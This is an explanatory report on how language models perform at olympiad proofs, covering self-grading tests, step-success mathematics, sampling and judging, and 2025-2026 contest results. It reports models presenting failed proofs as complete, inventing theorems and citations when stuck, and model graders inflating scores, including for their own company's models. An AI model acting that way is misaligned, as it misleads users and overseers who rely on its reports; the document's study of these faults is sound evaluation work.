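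None of this needs advanced mathematics, but a solver has to invent the strategy. o4-mini-high failed in all 100 attempts mentioned in Epoch AI's IMO preview, and models made no progress even when Burnham told them the answer and asked only for a strategy that achieves it.

The snail problem is one level above the USAMO polynomial problem on Chen's scale, but the gap seems to have been larger for the models. The missing step in the polynomial problem was just "n=k+1", and o4-mini-high could justify it once that step was supplied. A useful hint for the snail problem would have to give away much of the strategy.

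Failing one problem doesn't show that models can't invent new constructions, though. The snail problem also involves paths through a grid, and Epoch AI lists poor spatial intuition among language models' general weaknesses. A fairer test would use several problems that require a new construction but involve no geometry.

### Judging their own proofs

In his twelve-problem test on the 2024 IMO and 2025 USAMO, Burnham explicitly asked for a proof when a problem only said "find". He told the model to end with "A complete proof was not found" if it couldn't prove the statement rigorously. He then gave every solution that didn't end this way back to the same model in a fresh session and asked whether the proof was largely complete or had significant gaps.

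He had tried out various wordings on some of these problems, so he repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the twelve problems of the 2024 Putnam, which he had not used before. These are the results he reported on Lemmata, based on his own grading:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, IMO and USAMO | o3-mini-high, IMO and USAMO | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof, no failure reported | 3 | 1 | 7 |
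| Failed proof, no failure reported | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Failed proof, failure reported | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Valid proof, failure reported | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreported failures caught by the second review | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 3 |

The second review made Gemini's claims of success more trustworthy. Gemini had presented 9 proofs of the olympiad problems as complete, and 3 of them were valid. After the review, 5 remained, of which 3 were valid. Gemini never rejected a proof that Burnham thought was right. For o3-mini-high, at most one of the 6 proofs that remained was valid.

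Even if both models were equally good at spotting failures, a gap as large as 4 against 1 would appear about a quarter of the time. Each model also reviewed its own proofs, and o3-mini's errors may have been harder to spot.

The automated grading in *Proof or Bluff?* is better evidence that o3-mini was a poor judge, because it did not depend on a single human grader. There, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. o4-mini looked much better at grading some models but hardly better at grading others. It gave the May version of R1 an average of 12.0 points, close to the human judges' 12.6, but it gave o1-pro 12.8 where the humans gave 1.2, which put o1-pro slightly ahead of R1. The researchers estimated that o4-mini's bias gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points.

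Gemini also made mistakes as a judge. Two olympiad proofs survived its second review. One had the right final answer, but Burnham thought its citations were all made up. The other was for the snail problem, where Gemini flagged a gap but judged that it wasn't critical. Burnham wondered whether it excused the gap because it accepted the final answer as right. On Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, however, Gemini accepted a wrong answer in both rounds but still found the flaw in the logic during the second.

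The one failed Putnam proof that passed both checks approximated a sum with an integral and reached the right answer without a rigorous argument. Gemini's chain of thought contained signs that the proof wasn't quite rigorous, but the second review covered only the final write-up. Including the chain of thought in that review might have been enough to catch the gap.

Burnham also tried the method on six open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Gemini reported failure on four, and the second review rejected a fifth. In at least one case Gemini had already identified the problem as unsolved, so a report of failure doesn't always mean that it found a hole in its proof. The sixth proof passed both checks although it rested entirely on a theorem that Burnham believed was fictitious. When he asked about the theorem separately, Gemini accepted it as real without web search and rejected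 it with search turned on. Some of its errors in judging proofs therefore came from not looking something up, which is easier to fix than failing to follow an argument.

The Putnam results probably overstate Gemini's ability somewhat. Two of the problems it solved were unusually easy for their position, and the contest took place before Google released the model, so solutions may have been in its training data. Burnham was also unsure about his marks. He had spent less time on these problems and suggested that perhaps only five of the eight proofs that passed were valid. If so, the second review caught two of five failures on the Putnam and six of eleven across both contests.

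The table below gives the evidence for each ability. One person, Burnham, did the grading in the self-judging tests and read the outputs in the hint tests and the search for the reduction, so the last three rows depend heavily on his judgement.

| Ability | What models managed | Where they failed | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Recognised Gabriel graphs; produced the Hankel formula from memory | Invented theorems and papers when stuck | Some problems may have been in the training data |
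| Executing a plan | Solved the rotated parabola by calculation; o4-mini-high proved 2024 IMO Problem 2 after a hint | Skipped steps as "trivial" | Few tests with hints, and Gemini did not use the one on Problem 2 |
| Finding a reduction | Experimental models found one by long algebra on 2025 IMO Problem 1 | Never reduced the USAMO polynomial to n = k + 1 in dozens of samples | Mostly one step of one problem, which may be harder than it looks |
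| Inventing a construction | No success on the snail problem | o4-mini-high failed in all 100 samples | One problem, which also involves spatial reasoning |
| Judging a proof | Gemini 2.5 Pro's second review caught 6 of 9 unreported failures | o3-mini-high's second review caught 1 of 6 | Small samples and uncertain grading |

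## How does success on single steps translate into a full solution?

A proof fails if one essential step fails, so a model can get most steps right and still solve very few problems. Suppose that a proof has m steps, and let pᵢ be the probability that a model gets step i right when it already has the earlier ones. The probability of a full solution in one attempt is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

A model that gets each step of a seven-step proof right 70% of the time completes the proof in 8% of attempts. At 90% per step, it completes the proof in 48% of attempts. But if it gets each of six steps right 90% of the time and the remaining step right only 1% of the time, it completes the proof in 0.5% of attempts.

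The step success rates in this last case average 77%, higher than the uniform 70%, yet the model solves the problem about one-fifteenth as often. Someone who counted the correct steps in failed attempts could easily pick the wrong model as the one closer to a full solution. With 32 independent attempts and a judge that always recognises a valid proof, the model with a 70% success rate on every step solves the problem about 94% of the time, and the model with the bottleneck about 16%. The second model would need more than 500 attempts to reach 94%.

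The forecasts should differ too. When errors are spread evenly over the steps, raising reliability from 70% to 90% per step makes full solutions almost six times as common. With a bottleneck, a general gain in reliability has little effect. Perfecting the other six steps would raise the success rate only from 0.5% to 1%, while raising the rare step from 1% to 50% would bring it to 27%. A forecaster then has to guess whether the next models will find that one step. Burnham's expectation that minor improvements would be enough fits evenly spread errors. But he could not get any model to produce the reduction in Problem 2, which looks more like a bottleneck.

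### The product rule on real proofs

*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough check of this rule. The researchers split textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 single steps. Models had to prove the steps, and separately the whole exercises, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For each step, the models received the facts that the solution had already established, which matches the definition of pᵢ.

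The exercises have 8.66 steps on average, so raising a model's success rate on single steps to the power of 8.66 gives a crude prediction of its success rate on whole exercises. The table compares this prediction with first-attempt results on a sample of 280 steps and the 280 exercises they came from.

| Model | Single steps proved | Whole exercises proved | Product rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
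| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.5% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8B) | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.003% |

The prediction is almost exact for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, but more than a thousand times too low for Goedel-Prover, a small model specialised in Lean. This is probably because exercises differ in length and difficulty. The rule uses averages, so it doesn't account for a weak model that fails most steps in the book but can still prove a few short exercises whose steps are all easy. The match for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore partly luck. The sample may also differ from the full set in average length, and the limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt probably reduced success on whole proofs more than on single steps.

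With eight attempts at each item, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 proved the same share of steps, 87.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol proved 21.4% of the exercises and Claude 13.9%. Each single-step item states what to prove next, while in a whole proof the model has to work that out. The models of spring 2025 were weakest at this on the olympiad problems, so a model can score high on single steps and still be weak at a skill that full solutions require.

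### Other routes and linked steps

If each pᵢ is conditional on the earlier steps, the product is exact for one fixed route through a proof, but there may be several routes. Suppose the model with the 1% step takes a different route in one attempt out of twenty, and that this route has seven steps, each with a 90% chance of success. Its overall success rate rises from 0.5% to 2.9%, with most of its solutions coming from the rarer route. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 attempts rises from 16% to 61%.

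The results of Xie and colleagues suggest that models use routes other than the textbook's. When three small Lean provers tried the textbook's steps separately, they proved only 75% to 79% of the steps from exercises they fully solved. If the textbook's route were the only one, that share should be close to 100%. Some of the gap could be chance, since each prover had only eight attempts per item, but it seems likely that the provers often solved exercises without some of the textbook's steps.

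Steps can also succeed or fail together. Imagine that each of the seven steps is right in 70% of attempts, but always in the same attempts, because everything depends on choosing a good approach at the start. The model then solves the problem 70% of the time, but multiplying the seven separate frequencies gives 8%. The formula still holds, since p₁ is 0.7 and all the later probabilities are 1, but this can't be seen from the separate frequencies alone.

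### Going back and trying again

So far, each attempt has ended at the first failed step. A reasoning model can instead notice a mistake and try the step again. If it keeps all its earlier progress, a model with a 70% success rate per step needs an average of ten tries in total to complete seven steps. If it is allowed 14 tries, it finishes the proof 97% of the time. With the same number of tries, the model with the 1% step finishes only 7% of the time.

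Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, derive general formulas for an AI agent that has to pass k milestones in order. It has a small probability p of passing each one and a total of B tries. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its probability of finishing is about

B × pᵏ.

If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the probability is about

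(B × p)ᵏ / k!.

Both approximations hold only while finishing is still unlikely. In that range, doubling the number of tries doubles the first probability but multiplies the second by 2ᵏ, or 16 for four milestones. Longer thinking time can therefore help a model much more if it keeps its partial results.

To benefit from revising a proof, a model has to notice which step failed. The models that took the 2025 USAMO nearly always presented wrong proofs as finished, so they had no reason to revise them. A Lean checker removes this difficulty for formal proofs. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) describes a system that splits a theorem into sub-problems, tries to prove each one separately, and writes a new plan if some remain unsolved. According to the paper, one of the sub-problems may become the bottleneck if the split is poor.

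### Many attempts and an imperfect judge

Repeated sampling means running the same model many times on the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once. On a set of short-answer mathematics problems, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. But on a set of programming problems, no Pythia model of any size solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

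The mathematics figures probably overstate how often models would succeed at proofs, because a correct final answer counted as a success however the model reached it. Over ten thousand attempts, a model could easily guess a short answer, but it would be very unlikely to produce a correct proof by luck.

Coverage usually rose smoothly, and for most models and tasks Brown and colleagues could fit it with

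coverage ≈ exp(a × kᵇ),

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to the data. This is puzzling at first. On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. The fitted curve approaches full coverage much more slowly.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the spread of success rates across problems. Each problem follows the exponential rule, but a few have success rates so low that they hold down the average even after many attempts. For example, if success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1/(k + 1) of the problems would remain unsolved after k attempts, which is 3% after 32 attempts and 1% after 99.

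An average success rate can mislead forecasters about how much extra attempts will help. Suppose 8% of a model's attempts at a set of problems succeed. If its success rate is 8% on every problem, it will solve about 93% of them when given 32 attempts at each. If its rate is 16% on half the problems and zero on the rest, it will solve only about 50%.

With N attempts per problem, nobody can measure a success rate well below 1/N. Schaeffer and colleagues get around this by fitting a curve to the success rates across the whole set, including the number of problems whose rates are too low to measure. In tests on artificial data, this predicted the effect of more attempts much better than extending the observed trend. The method needs a large set of problems, though, and it can't show whether a particular unsolved problem needs a thousand attempts or a million.

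Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, can be far higher than the success rate after one answer is selected. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on the mathematics problems from 82.9% to 98.4%. The success rate of the best method for selecting an answer without knowing the correct one rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

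Picking out the correct attempt is no easier for proofs. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) reports that models such as o1, o3-mini and the original R1 performed at or near chance when telling correct olympiad proofs from clearly wrong ones. A model that chooses at random among 32 attempts is no more likely to submit a correct proof than if it had made only one.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much a better judge helps when choosing among a model's proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and human experts graded all of them. Always picking the best of the 16 would have earned an average of 4.62 points out of 7. When o3 itself judged each proof as simply correct or incorrect, its picks averaged 2.48. ProofGrader, which takes the median of five o3 gradings, reached 4.14, but it was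 given a reference solution and a marking scheme. A model in a contest has neither, so 4.14 probably overestimates what it would score by choosing among its own proofs.

Even a fairly good judge is much less useful when valid proofs are rare. Imagine one that accepts every valid proof and one in ten invalid ones. Among the accepted proofs, the valid share is

p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − p)).

The share of accepted proofs that are valid is 47% when the model's success rate p is 8%, but only 5% when p is 0.5%. More attempts don't improve this share, because false acceptances grow in proportion to valid proofs. The table applies this judge and the retries described earlier to the seven-step proof.

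| Success rate per step | One attempt | 32 attempts, perfect judge | 32 attempts, judge that accepts 10% of invalid proofs | 14 tries at steps, keeping progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven at 70% | 8% | 94% | 47% | 97% |
| All seven at 90% | 48% | over 99% | 90% | over 99% |
| Six at 90%, one at 1% | 0.5% | 16% | 5% | 7% |

### What a run of failures can rule out

A model that fails every time may still have a fair chance of success. If its success rate is p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the rate,

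p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Four failures give a bound of 53%, and a hundred failures give about 3%.

A model that scored zero on all four attempts at Problem 2 in *Proof or Bluff?* could therefore still have a 50% chance of solving it on each attempt. The four strongest models all averaged 0.0 on that problem, and treating them as one model with 16 failures lowers the upper bound on the success rate to 17%. Burnham's dozens of extra samples limit the rate of finding the missing reduction more tightly. Three dozen failures, for example, would rule out a rate above 8%.

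But a model that solves a problem 8% of the time has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. So even a few dozen failures can't show that a problem is out of reach for a system that makes many attempts and has a good judge. The bounds also apply only to the model, prompt and thinking time tested. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong strategy under one prompt might choose a better one under another.

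### Why points and hints mislead

Partial credit depends heavily on where in the proof the hard step comes, even though it seems to offer more information than a count of full solutions. In the earlier example, the model completes one step only 1% of the time. If each step earns a point and an attempt ends at its first failure, the model averages 4.2 points when that step comes last and 0.05 when it comes first, though its chance of a full solution is 0.5% in both cases. A model that succeeds at every step 70% of the time averages only 2.1 points but is far more likely to solve the problem.

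Marking schemes give points for parts of the written argument, and the points may have little to do with how hard each part is to find. Ma and colleagues show a scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, based on a reference solution. It gives only 1 point for the reduction, which no model produced in Burnham's tests, and 2 points for the final lemma, which follows from a standard theorem.

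The difficulty of finding a step can be measured in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the probability of finding it. Because the probabilities of the steps in a proof multiply, their difficulties add. A 90% step has a difficulty of 0.15 bits and a 1% step has 6.6, so in the bottleneck example the rare step accounts for 88% of the total difficulty, although it may be worth only one point in seven.

Some researchers avoid the middle of the scale. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) allows its model judges to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and counts a proof as a pass if it earns at least 6. This discards some information about partial progress, but prevents a series of easy observations from earning about half the points.

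If someone supplies the rare step as a hint, the model in the example completes the proof 53% of the time, whether it would find that step itself once in a hundred attempts or once in a million. So we can't tell from o4-mini-high's proof of Problem 2 of the 2024 IMO, written after a hint from Burnham, how often the model or its successor would think of the trick. A hint may also steer the model away from bad approaches in later steps, so even the estimated probability of finishing given the rare step can be too high.

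### Milestones and expert help

Researchers who test AI agents for dangerous abilities have a similar problem estimating the success rate on long tasks that an agent almost never completes. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

Their milestone method uses the product rule to estimate how often an agent completes a full task. The researchers divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one as if it had already passed the earlier ones, usually from a human-written solution. They then multiply the success rates. This estimate varies less than one from running the whole task, because every milestone gets the same number of trials. For two milestones with 5% success rates, 100 trials at each give an estimate with about a tenth of the variance of one from 100 complete runs.

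Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten computer, logic and mathematics tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates fitted well, with the true rate outside the 97.5% interval for only one task. When they judged runs only by the final result, the method consistently underestimated the true rate, which fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

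The method underestimated agents because it didn't count successes that departed from the prescribed path, such as those where an agent passed milestones in another order. Højmark and colleagues expected this bias to be worse on other tasks, since they had deliberately chosen highly sequential ones. Olympiad problems often have several quite different solutions, so a checklist drawn from one of them would probably underestimate a model in the same way. The method could also overestimate a model, because a clean human-written start may be easier to continue from than the model's own untidy work.

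The milestone method can produce very strong claims from few trials. In one of Phuong's tests, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Forty failures on a whole task would give a 97.5% upper bound of about 8.8% on the success rate. The same forty failures spread over four milestones give a bound of about 0.006% for one uninterrupted run. This bound is much lower because the method assumes that the agent must pass all four milestones.

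What such a result implies about a full solution depends on how many retries the agent gets and whether it keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many tries at single milestones an agent with this record could make while its chance of finishing was guaranteed not to exceed 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, their formula gives that guarantee for up to 169 tries, and a computer-assisted calculation extends it to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the guarantee ends after 10 tries.

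Phuong's second method, expert best-of-N, is a formal version of giving hints. At each step, the agent produces N possible continuations, and the researchers rank them by the probability the model assigns them. An expert goes down the list and chooses the first one that seems to make progress. Choosing the i-th continuation counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, and the method estimates the probability of unaided success as the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the choices.

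This formula gives even the first continuation on the list a probability of only one half. Over seven steps, an agent whose first continuation was always good enough would get an estimate of 1/128 (0.8%), even if it could complete the task every time. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were always too low and had little relation to the true success rates. The right correction would compare the agent's probability of taking each step alone with its probability of taking it under the expert's guidance, but those probabilities can't be worked out from a continuation's position in the list.

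The expert can also choose only from what the model produces, which would not have included the reduction in Problem 2.

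## What did later models solve?

Experimental models solved all the easy and medium problems of an olympiad within four months of the failures on the 2025 USAMO. Released models didn't clearly do so until 2026, and in July of that year one solved all six problems of an IMO. The models had different numbers of attempts, and different people or models checked the proofs, so some results are much better evidence than others.

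### Deep Think and Problem 2

The first success on a medium problem came in May 2025, when Google announced that Deep Think had solved Problem 2 of that year's USAMO. Burnham couldn't get any model to produce the usual first step for this problem, which is about polynomials. Epoch AI describes it as medium-hard, and Burnham thought it needed careful use of background knowledge and some depth, but no very unusual idea.

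Google's claim shows that Deep Think could solve the problem, but not how often. Epoch AI's account of it doesn't mention how many attempts were made or any outside grader. A single answer from Deep Think is also hard to compare with one from an ordinary reasoning model. Luong and Lockhart explain that Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers, so it does some of the searching and choosing that a scaffold would otherwise do.

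### The gold medals of July 2025

Two months later, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each wrote one answer to every problem of the 2025 IMO. Both solved Problems 1 to 5 but failed Problem 6, scoring 35 points, the cut-off for gold.

Google's result is better confirmed. IMO coordinators, the officials who decide the marks, graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. According to Luong and Lockhart, the model worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. In 2024, Google's specialised systems solved four IMO problems, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 2025 score and said that graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. However, the IMO vouched only for the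 proofs, not for the model or how Google ran it, which it did not check.

The Independent reported that OpenAI did not officially enter the IMO. According to The Decoder, three former IMO medallists independently graded its proofs. OpenAI's proofs read more like rough notes than finished solutions, but Burnham, who examined proofs from both companies, wrote that the models had solved the five problems with no logical gaps.

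Neither company had to follow any formal rules for AI entrants. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes concerns about scientific validity and transparency, and notes that a student's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero. A company that tests its model privately can withhold a bad result, so the published gold medals may be the best of a larger number of attempts by AI companies.

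Even so, two perfect scores on five problems suggest high reliability. Suppose both models had the same chance of solving each problem. If that chance were below 74%, both would solve all five less than 5% of the time. Unreported failures would make this estimate too optimistic.

### How hard were the five problems?

The table gives Chen's difficulty rating for each problem and Burnham's view of what it requires. The last two columns show two released models' average marks out of 7 in MathArena's test on the same exam. Each average covers four entries, and the model selected each entry from 32 of its own drafts.

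| Problem | MOHS | Subject | What a human solution takes | Experimental models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics, geometry | A single insight | Solved, with a lot of algebra | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | A long grind | Solved by grinding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Trying the obvious things | Solved much as humans do | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | A fair amount of casework | Solved much as humans do | 3.3 | 5.3 |
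| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Trying the obvious things | Solved much as humans do | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Wrong answer | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Problem 3 shows what "the obvious things" can mean. It concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, such that f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a). Contestants had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) is never more than cn. The main steps are:

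1. Set b = a. Then f(a) divides a^a.
2. Try prime numbers. Either f(n) = n for every n, in which case c = 1 would be enough, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. The remaining steps assume that f(p) = 1.
3. Suppose that an odd prime r divides f(n). By step 1, r also divides n. Setting a = n and b = r shows that r divides r^n − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) has no odd prime factors and must be a power of 2.
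4. Set b = 3. Then f(n) divides 3^n − 1, and no power of 2 greater than 4n divides that number. So f(n) is at most 4n.
5. Find a function that reaches this limit. One example has f(4) = 16, so c = 4.

Most of these steps come from putting a well-chosen number into the condition and seeing what follows. The experimental models' proofs used this method with small variations. Burnham thought language models had been good at this kind of work for some time.

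Problem 6 gives a solver much less to start from. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlapping, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles. The minimum is 2,112, and a solver must find an arrangement that achieves it and prove that no arrangement uses fewer. No language model had found the right number when Burnham reviewed the results. A researcher at OpenAI said that the company's model at least indicated that it did not have the answer. If so, it had improved on the fault that bothered Marcus and Davis most, presenting failed proofs with confidence.

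### Better reliability or new ability?

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the medals showed better reliability but were little evidence about new abilities. The exam had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO has had as many as five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems have been rated 50. The results could therefore show that the models handled medium problems, but not how they would do on an ordinary hard one.

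The later models also had little room to improve on earlier results. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved Problem 3, rated 25, in one of its four entries, and MathArena thought it missed full marks on Problems 4 and 5 because of fairly minor logical errors. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 a year earlier. Harmonic's system, which also writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems in 2025, but none of them was as hard as the hardest problem AlphaProof had solved either.

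This argument works well for Problems 3, 4 and 5, where released models were already earning substantial credit, but less well for Problems 1 and 2. MathArena eventually tested six released models, which made 24 entries on each problem. None solved Problem 2, and at most one solved Problem 1. The models may have discarded some valid drafts when they chose their entries, but it's hard to explain so few successes by unreliability alone. The experimental models may have been able to do something on these two problems that the released ones could not.

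Burnham did think the improvement in reliability was a real accomplishment. The models had only one submission and had to get it right, and he saw this as relevant to other work where people can recognise a good result but a computer can't easily verify it.

### Released models in the summer of 2025

GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, did best in MathArena's test, with an average of 16.0 points, or 38%. It was followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (13.3), o3 (7.0), o4-mini (6.0), Grok 4 (5.0) and the May version of R1 (2.9). A student needed 19 points for a bronze medal. GPT-5's score is less reliable than Gemini's because GPT-5 came out after the problems were public and may have seen them in training.

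Scientific American reported that no released model had produced a fully correct solution, which seems to conflict with Epoch AI's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3. They probably counted differently. No model averaged 7 points on any problem, and Gemini's average of 5.0 on Problem 3 means that at least one of its four entries lost marks. Epoch AI counted the best of the four. If Scientific American meant that every entry was incomplete, the two reports do contradict each other, and Epoch AI's is more specific. GPT-5's later result is clearer, because four entries can average 6.8 only if at least two earn all 7 points.

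These scores depended heavily on selecting among drafts. Balunovic and colleagues report that a judge who looked through some of the raw drafts found many of them very weak, and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without selection. The judge also noticed that some rejected drafts were more coherent than the chosen ones but contained more factual errors. GPT-5's four entries on each of the six problems cost about $200 in total.

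A model's score on the USAMO was a poor guide to its score on the IMO. The May version of R1 had the highest average on the USAMO, at 12.6 points, but the lowest on the IMO. o3 fell from 9.1 to 7.0 and o4-mini from 8.0 to 6.0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 10.3 to 13.3. R1, o3 and o4-mini did worse on the IMO even though they could choose among 32 drafts there and not on the USAMO. They may have seen the USAMO problems in training, or the IMO may have suited them less well.

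Balunovic and colleagues saw fewer proofs put in boxes than in the spring, and fewer cases of a model assuming that every problem has a numerical answer. Gemini still made up theorems when it was stuck, though less often than on the USAMO. Grok 4 often gave a final answer with no explanation.

Google then released a variation of its gold-medal model. In Google's own tests, this version scored 61% on the 2025 IMO, which is about 26 points and enough for bronze. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, commissioned by Google but under Epoch AI's editorial control, tested it on two problems from the 2024 IMO. The problems were public before the model's training data ended, so it could have solved them from memory. Even so, it failed all ten attempts at each.

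One was the snail problem, where the answer is 3. Deep Think gave that answer four times, always with completely wrong reasoning. It had Turbo, the snail, walk down two neighbouring columns and then tried to prove that a third attempt must succeed, without describing that attempt. Four other times, it answered 2,022.

The other was the problem rated 40 that AlphaProof had solved. It concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs, and asks how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take. The answer is 2, but Deep Think said 1 in nine of its ten attempts. In the tenth it found a function with two values, which is part of the solution, but then made up a result to rule out more. It also proved several of the standard properties that people check first, such as f(0) = 0. Epoch AI considered the sum f(x) + f(−x) the crux, and Deep Think made no progress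 on it, so counting the steps it completed would overstate how close it came.

Ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. But together with the 61% score, they show that no publicly available model could yet reliably solve medium problems, let alone hard ones.

### The 2026 USAMO

MathArena tested models on the 2026 USAMO shortly after the contest ended on 22 March. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, scored 95.24%, according to Enterprise DNA. No model had scored more than 30% in MathArena's test on the previous year's USAMO. The Pro version of GPT-5.4 has a label dated 5 March, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko, so the model was probably finished before the problems were published.

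The table compares this result with others on the same exam. The human figures come from *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). Model scores are converted to points where the source gives only a percentage.

| Solver | Points (of 42) | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41.0 | Three models, for Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | Three models, for MathArena |
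| MiniMax M3 | 36 | Two models |
| SU-01 with a scaffold | 35 | Human experts |
| Best of 340 human contestants | 35 | Contest graders |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | Three models, for MathArena |
| Gold cut-off | 25 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | Three models, for MathArena |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 18.7 | Three models, for MathArena |
| Median human contestant | 6 | Contest graders |

Even without a breakdown by problem, GPT-5.4's total shows that it did well on every problem. It lost an average of 2 points per exam, so even if it lost them all on the same problem, it would still average 5 out of 7 there. It therefore earned most of the marks in both hard slots, which no released model had come close to doing in MathArena's 2025 tests.

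GPT-5.4 scored about twice as many points as Claude Opus 4.6, although the two came out within weeks of each other. A prediction that "the next models" would solve an exam's easy and medium problems could therefore hold for the best model in a generation but not for another leading one.

### Can models grade these proofs?

In 2025, MathArena relied on human graders because it didn't trust models to grade proofs. In 2026, it used a jury of three frontier models, partly to counter models' tendency to grade their own work too generously.

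Anthropic followed MathArena's method when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's system card, the lowest of the three judges' marks counted. This protects against a single lenient judge, but not against a mistake that all three miss. The summary also warns that two of the judges were Anthropic models.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3% in Anthropic's results and 47% in MathArena's, a small sign that the Anthropic judges weren't especially generous to the company's models. But the difference is only 2 points on a 42-point exam and could easily be chance. The one-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 is also too small to support much of a conclusion.

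MiniMax M3's score is weaker evidence. It comes from LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026*, a leaderboard that lists only this model. Two judge models graded the proofs, and the lower mark counted.

### A small model and a larger set of problems

SU-01, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, has 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. An automatic grader gave its single-pass proofs 15 points on the 2026 USAMO and 21 on the 2025 IMO. When the model used a scaffold to repeatedly check and revise its proofs, human experts gave it 35 points on each exam.

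With the scaffold, SU-01 got full marks on five problems of each exam. Its five on the IMO were the same ones the experimental models had solved a year earlier. It solved Problem 2 without the scaffold, though no released model had solved that problem in MathArena's 2025 test. Li and colleagues removed training problems that overlapped with their tests, but the IMO problems and solutions had been public for months, so the USAMO result is more convincing.

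On the USAMO, SU-01 solved both problems in the hard slots but failed Problem 2, which is in a medium slot. Li and colleagues found that the model did best when it could turn a problem into a rigid formal one. It solved Problem 3, a geometry problem, with complex numbers instead of the angle arguments and extra lines contestants normally use. Its proof of Problem 2 had gaps in an argument about a strategy. Problem difficulty still differed for humans and models, so a forecast that models will solve "the medium problems" can fail even while they solve harder ones.

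Each olympiad has only six problems, so Google's researchers built IMO-ProofBench, a larger set of proof problems with a basic and an advanced part. Li and colleagues reported these scores in May 2026:

| Model | Basic | Advanced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-High | 96.7% | 64.8% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.2% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| SU-01 with a scaffold | 91.0% | 49.5% | 70.2% |
| SU-01 | 77.1% | 38.1% | 57.6% |
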